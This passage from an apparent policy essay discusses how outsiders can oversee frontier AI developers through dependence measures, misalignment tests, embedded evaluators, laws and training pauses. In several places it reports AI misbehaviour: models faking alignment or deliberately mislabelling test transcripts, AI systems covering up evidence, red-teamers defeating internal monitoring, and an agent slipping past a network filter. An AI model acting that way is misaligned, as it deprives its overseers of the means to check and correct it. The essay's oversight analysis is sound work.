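No single company has all of this. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers may never learn of those weaknesses. Several firms may adapt the model before it reaches customers, and these are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, but would also hold the others responsible according to what they knew and could have prevented.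 A regulator could apply the same idea to reporting, with suppliers counting tasks and customers reporting harm.

Companies can measure their own dependence without waiting for a regulator. The payroll company could plant 100 harmless bugs among its agent's changes in a copy of the system and count how many its engineers catch. If they catch 80 this year and 55 next year, they are checking less well, even if the review statistics suggest otherwise.

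### Testing for misalignment

To gather evidence about misalignment, a developer first needs tests that models can't recognise. It could check its tests by mixing 100 test transcripts with 100 from real work and asking the model which are tests. If the model labels about 100 of the 200 correctly, it is probably guessing, but if it labels 180 correctly, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its behaviour at work. A model could mislabel transcripts on purpose, so the developer would also need to look at its internal activity.

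The second requirement is a complete record of how agents behave inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposal for investigating incidents, in which investigators read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. The records also need protection. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes an October 2026 warning that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should treat logging tools as critical to security. In the same month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

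The third requirement is reviewers who can see all of this and publish what they find. Since September 2026, developers have begun to provide some of that access.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside reviewer who works within an AI company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

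Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's own conditions for evaluating frontier models. Evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Their expertise must include recognizing when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the ones for METR's October review of the misalignment argument, which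 Anthropic could have blocked.

The other arrangements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
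| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Four months, and limits on publishing what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

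Apollo's assignment is well suited to filling the gap in evidence. It will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

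thezvi argues that the OpenAI agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This criticism seems right, although the agreements are still an improvement on having no evaluators inside.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one researcher's account of the effect on its staff. Even if the company was right to fire them, other employees may now say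 less to evaluators.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it. METR relies on donations. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued against this kind of overlap in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike those banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

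Companies have a fair reason to limit access, since outsiders can leak secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The risk of leaks is a reason for evaluators to work on company hardware, as METR does at Anthropic, but a weak reason to stop them from seeing the evidence.

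Even the best of these arrangements would provide little evidence about errors and dependence, because most of the exposure and harm would appear in customer data, which METR cannot access at Anthropic.

### Measuring research with and without AI

A developer could estimate how much newer AI agents speed up its research by taking 60 similar projects and randomly assigning last year's agents to half of them. If those projects took 30 days on average and the others took 20, the newer agents would have made the work about one and a half times as fast. The experiment would delay 30 projects by an average of ten days. It would also measure only the speedup on separate projects, not the effect across the company, where a breakthrough in one project can help all the others. Nobody can measure that company-wide effect directly, because doing so would require running the same company twice, once with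 AI assistance and once without.

Only developers can run such an experiment, but evaluators could check the design and the data. Developers could make their results comparable by following the approach of METR's early-2026 study of four companies. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, asked each about trends in its pace of progress, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. A quarterly figure calculated the same way at each company would reveal little about training methods, so the usual argument for redaction would be weaker.

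### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As Williams and Freund mention, it requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These cover developers' internal use of their models and go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer, so a deleted customer database would not count.

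New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and will add its own incident reporting requirement. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but doesn't require them to report how often the AI is wrong.

In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it is unclear what that means. The EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring would require logs and reports of serious incidents, which is probably the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a count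 of errors. The EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

These laws give governments some of the evidence about misalignment but very little about errors or the pace of research. State laws might not last. Zvi reports that a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic would have overridden much of state law. The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to hire outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

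### Limiting access and limiting pace

The payroll company can stop its agent from editing the code that handles bank details. This prevents mistakes and sabotage in that code, regardless of what other companies do. An AI developer can likewise keep agents away from the code that trains their successors, but this slows its work, which it may be reluctant to accept while its rivals carry on.

Most of the pauses of 2026 were local measures of this kind. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to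 the Press Trust of India, the trigger was an agent that got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that probed US government websites.

These pauses gave the companies time to repair their safeguards. Neither company needed its rivals to join in, because each benefited from its own repairs. But a two-week pause would do little about accelerated research, because it would delay only one company, and only by two weeks.

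Slowing the whole field is harder. If a developer with a three-month lead halves its pace and its closest rival doesn't, the rival will catch up in six months. This is the collective-action problem that led Anthropic to drop its implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund describe another difficulty that Anthropic raised, which is that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers a costly pause.

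Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Amodei, in his September essay, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October, makes a stronger argument. thezvi quotes him as saying that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, because nobody yet knows how to solve it. If he is right, a company can't fix the problem by hiring more engineers, and should wait for the science before it builds much more capable models.

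One argument against a slowdown is that it would benefit developers who ignore it, and they may be less careful. It would also delay useful products, including medical ones, and safety researchers would wait longer for better AI to help them. Developers could keep buying chips during the slowdown and make up much of the lost time afterwards. Some people at the companies also think that developers learn what is dangerous by releasing models in stages. Miles Brundage, who once promoted that approach, replies that it doesn't justify releasing models with flaws the developer already knows about.

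Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals would join a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would cut the probability of a catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent if they joined, but raise it to 12 percent if they didn't, because less careful companies would take the lead. It would then be worth trying only if the chance of their joining was above two in three. If their joining would cut the probability by 3 points instead of 1, that chance would only need to be above 40 percent.

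A developer can avoid most of that gamble by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. A conditional promise is much easier to justify than stopping alone, but it requires a way to check that everyone is keeping it. Evaluators would need to see each company's computing power, current training runs and results for unreleased models. METR saw much of this at Anthropic for its study of the company's pace, but the first phase of METR's work at OpenAI covers only one training run.
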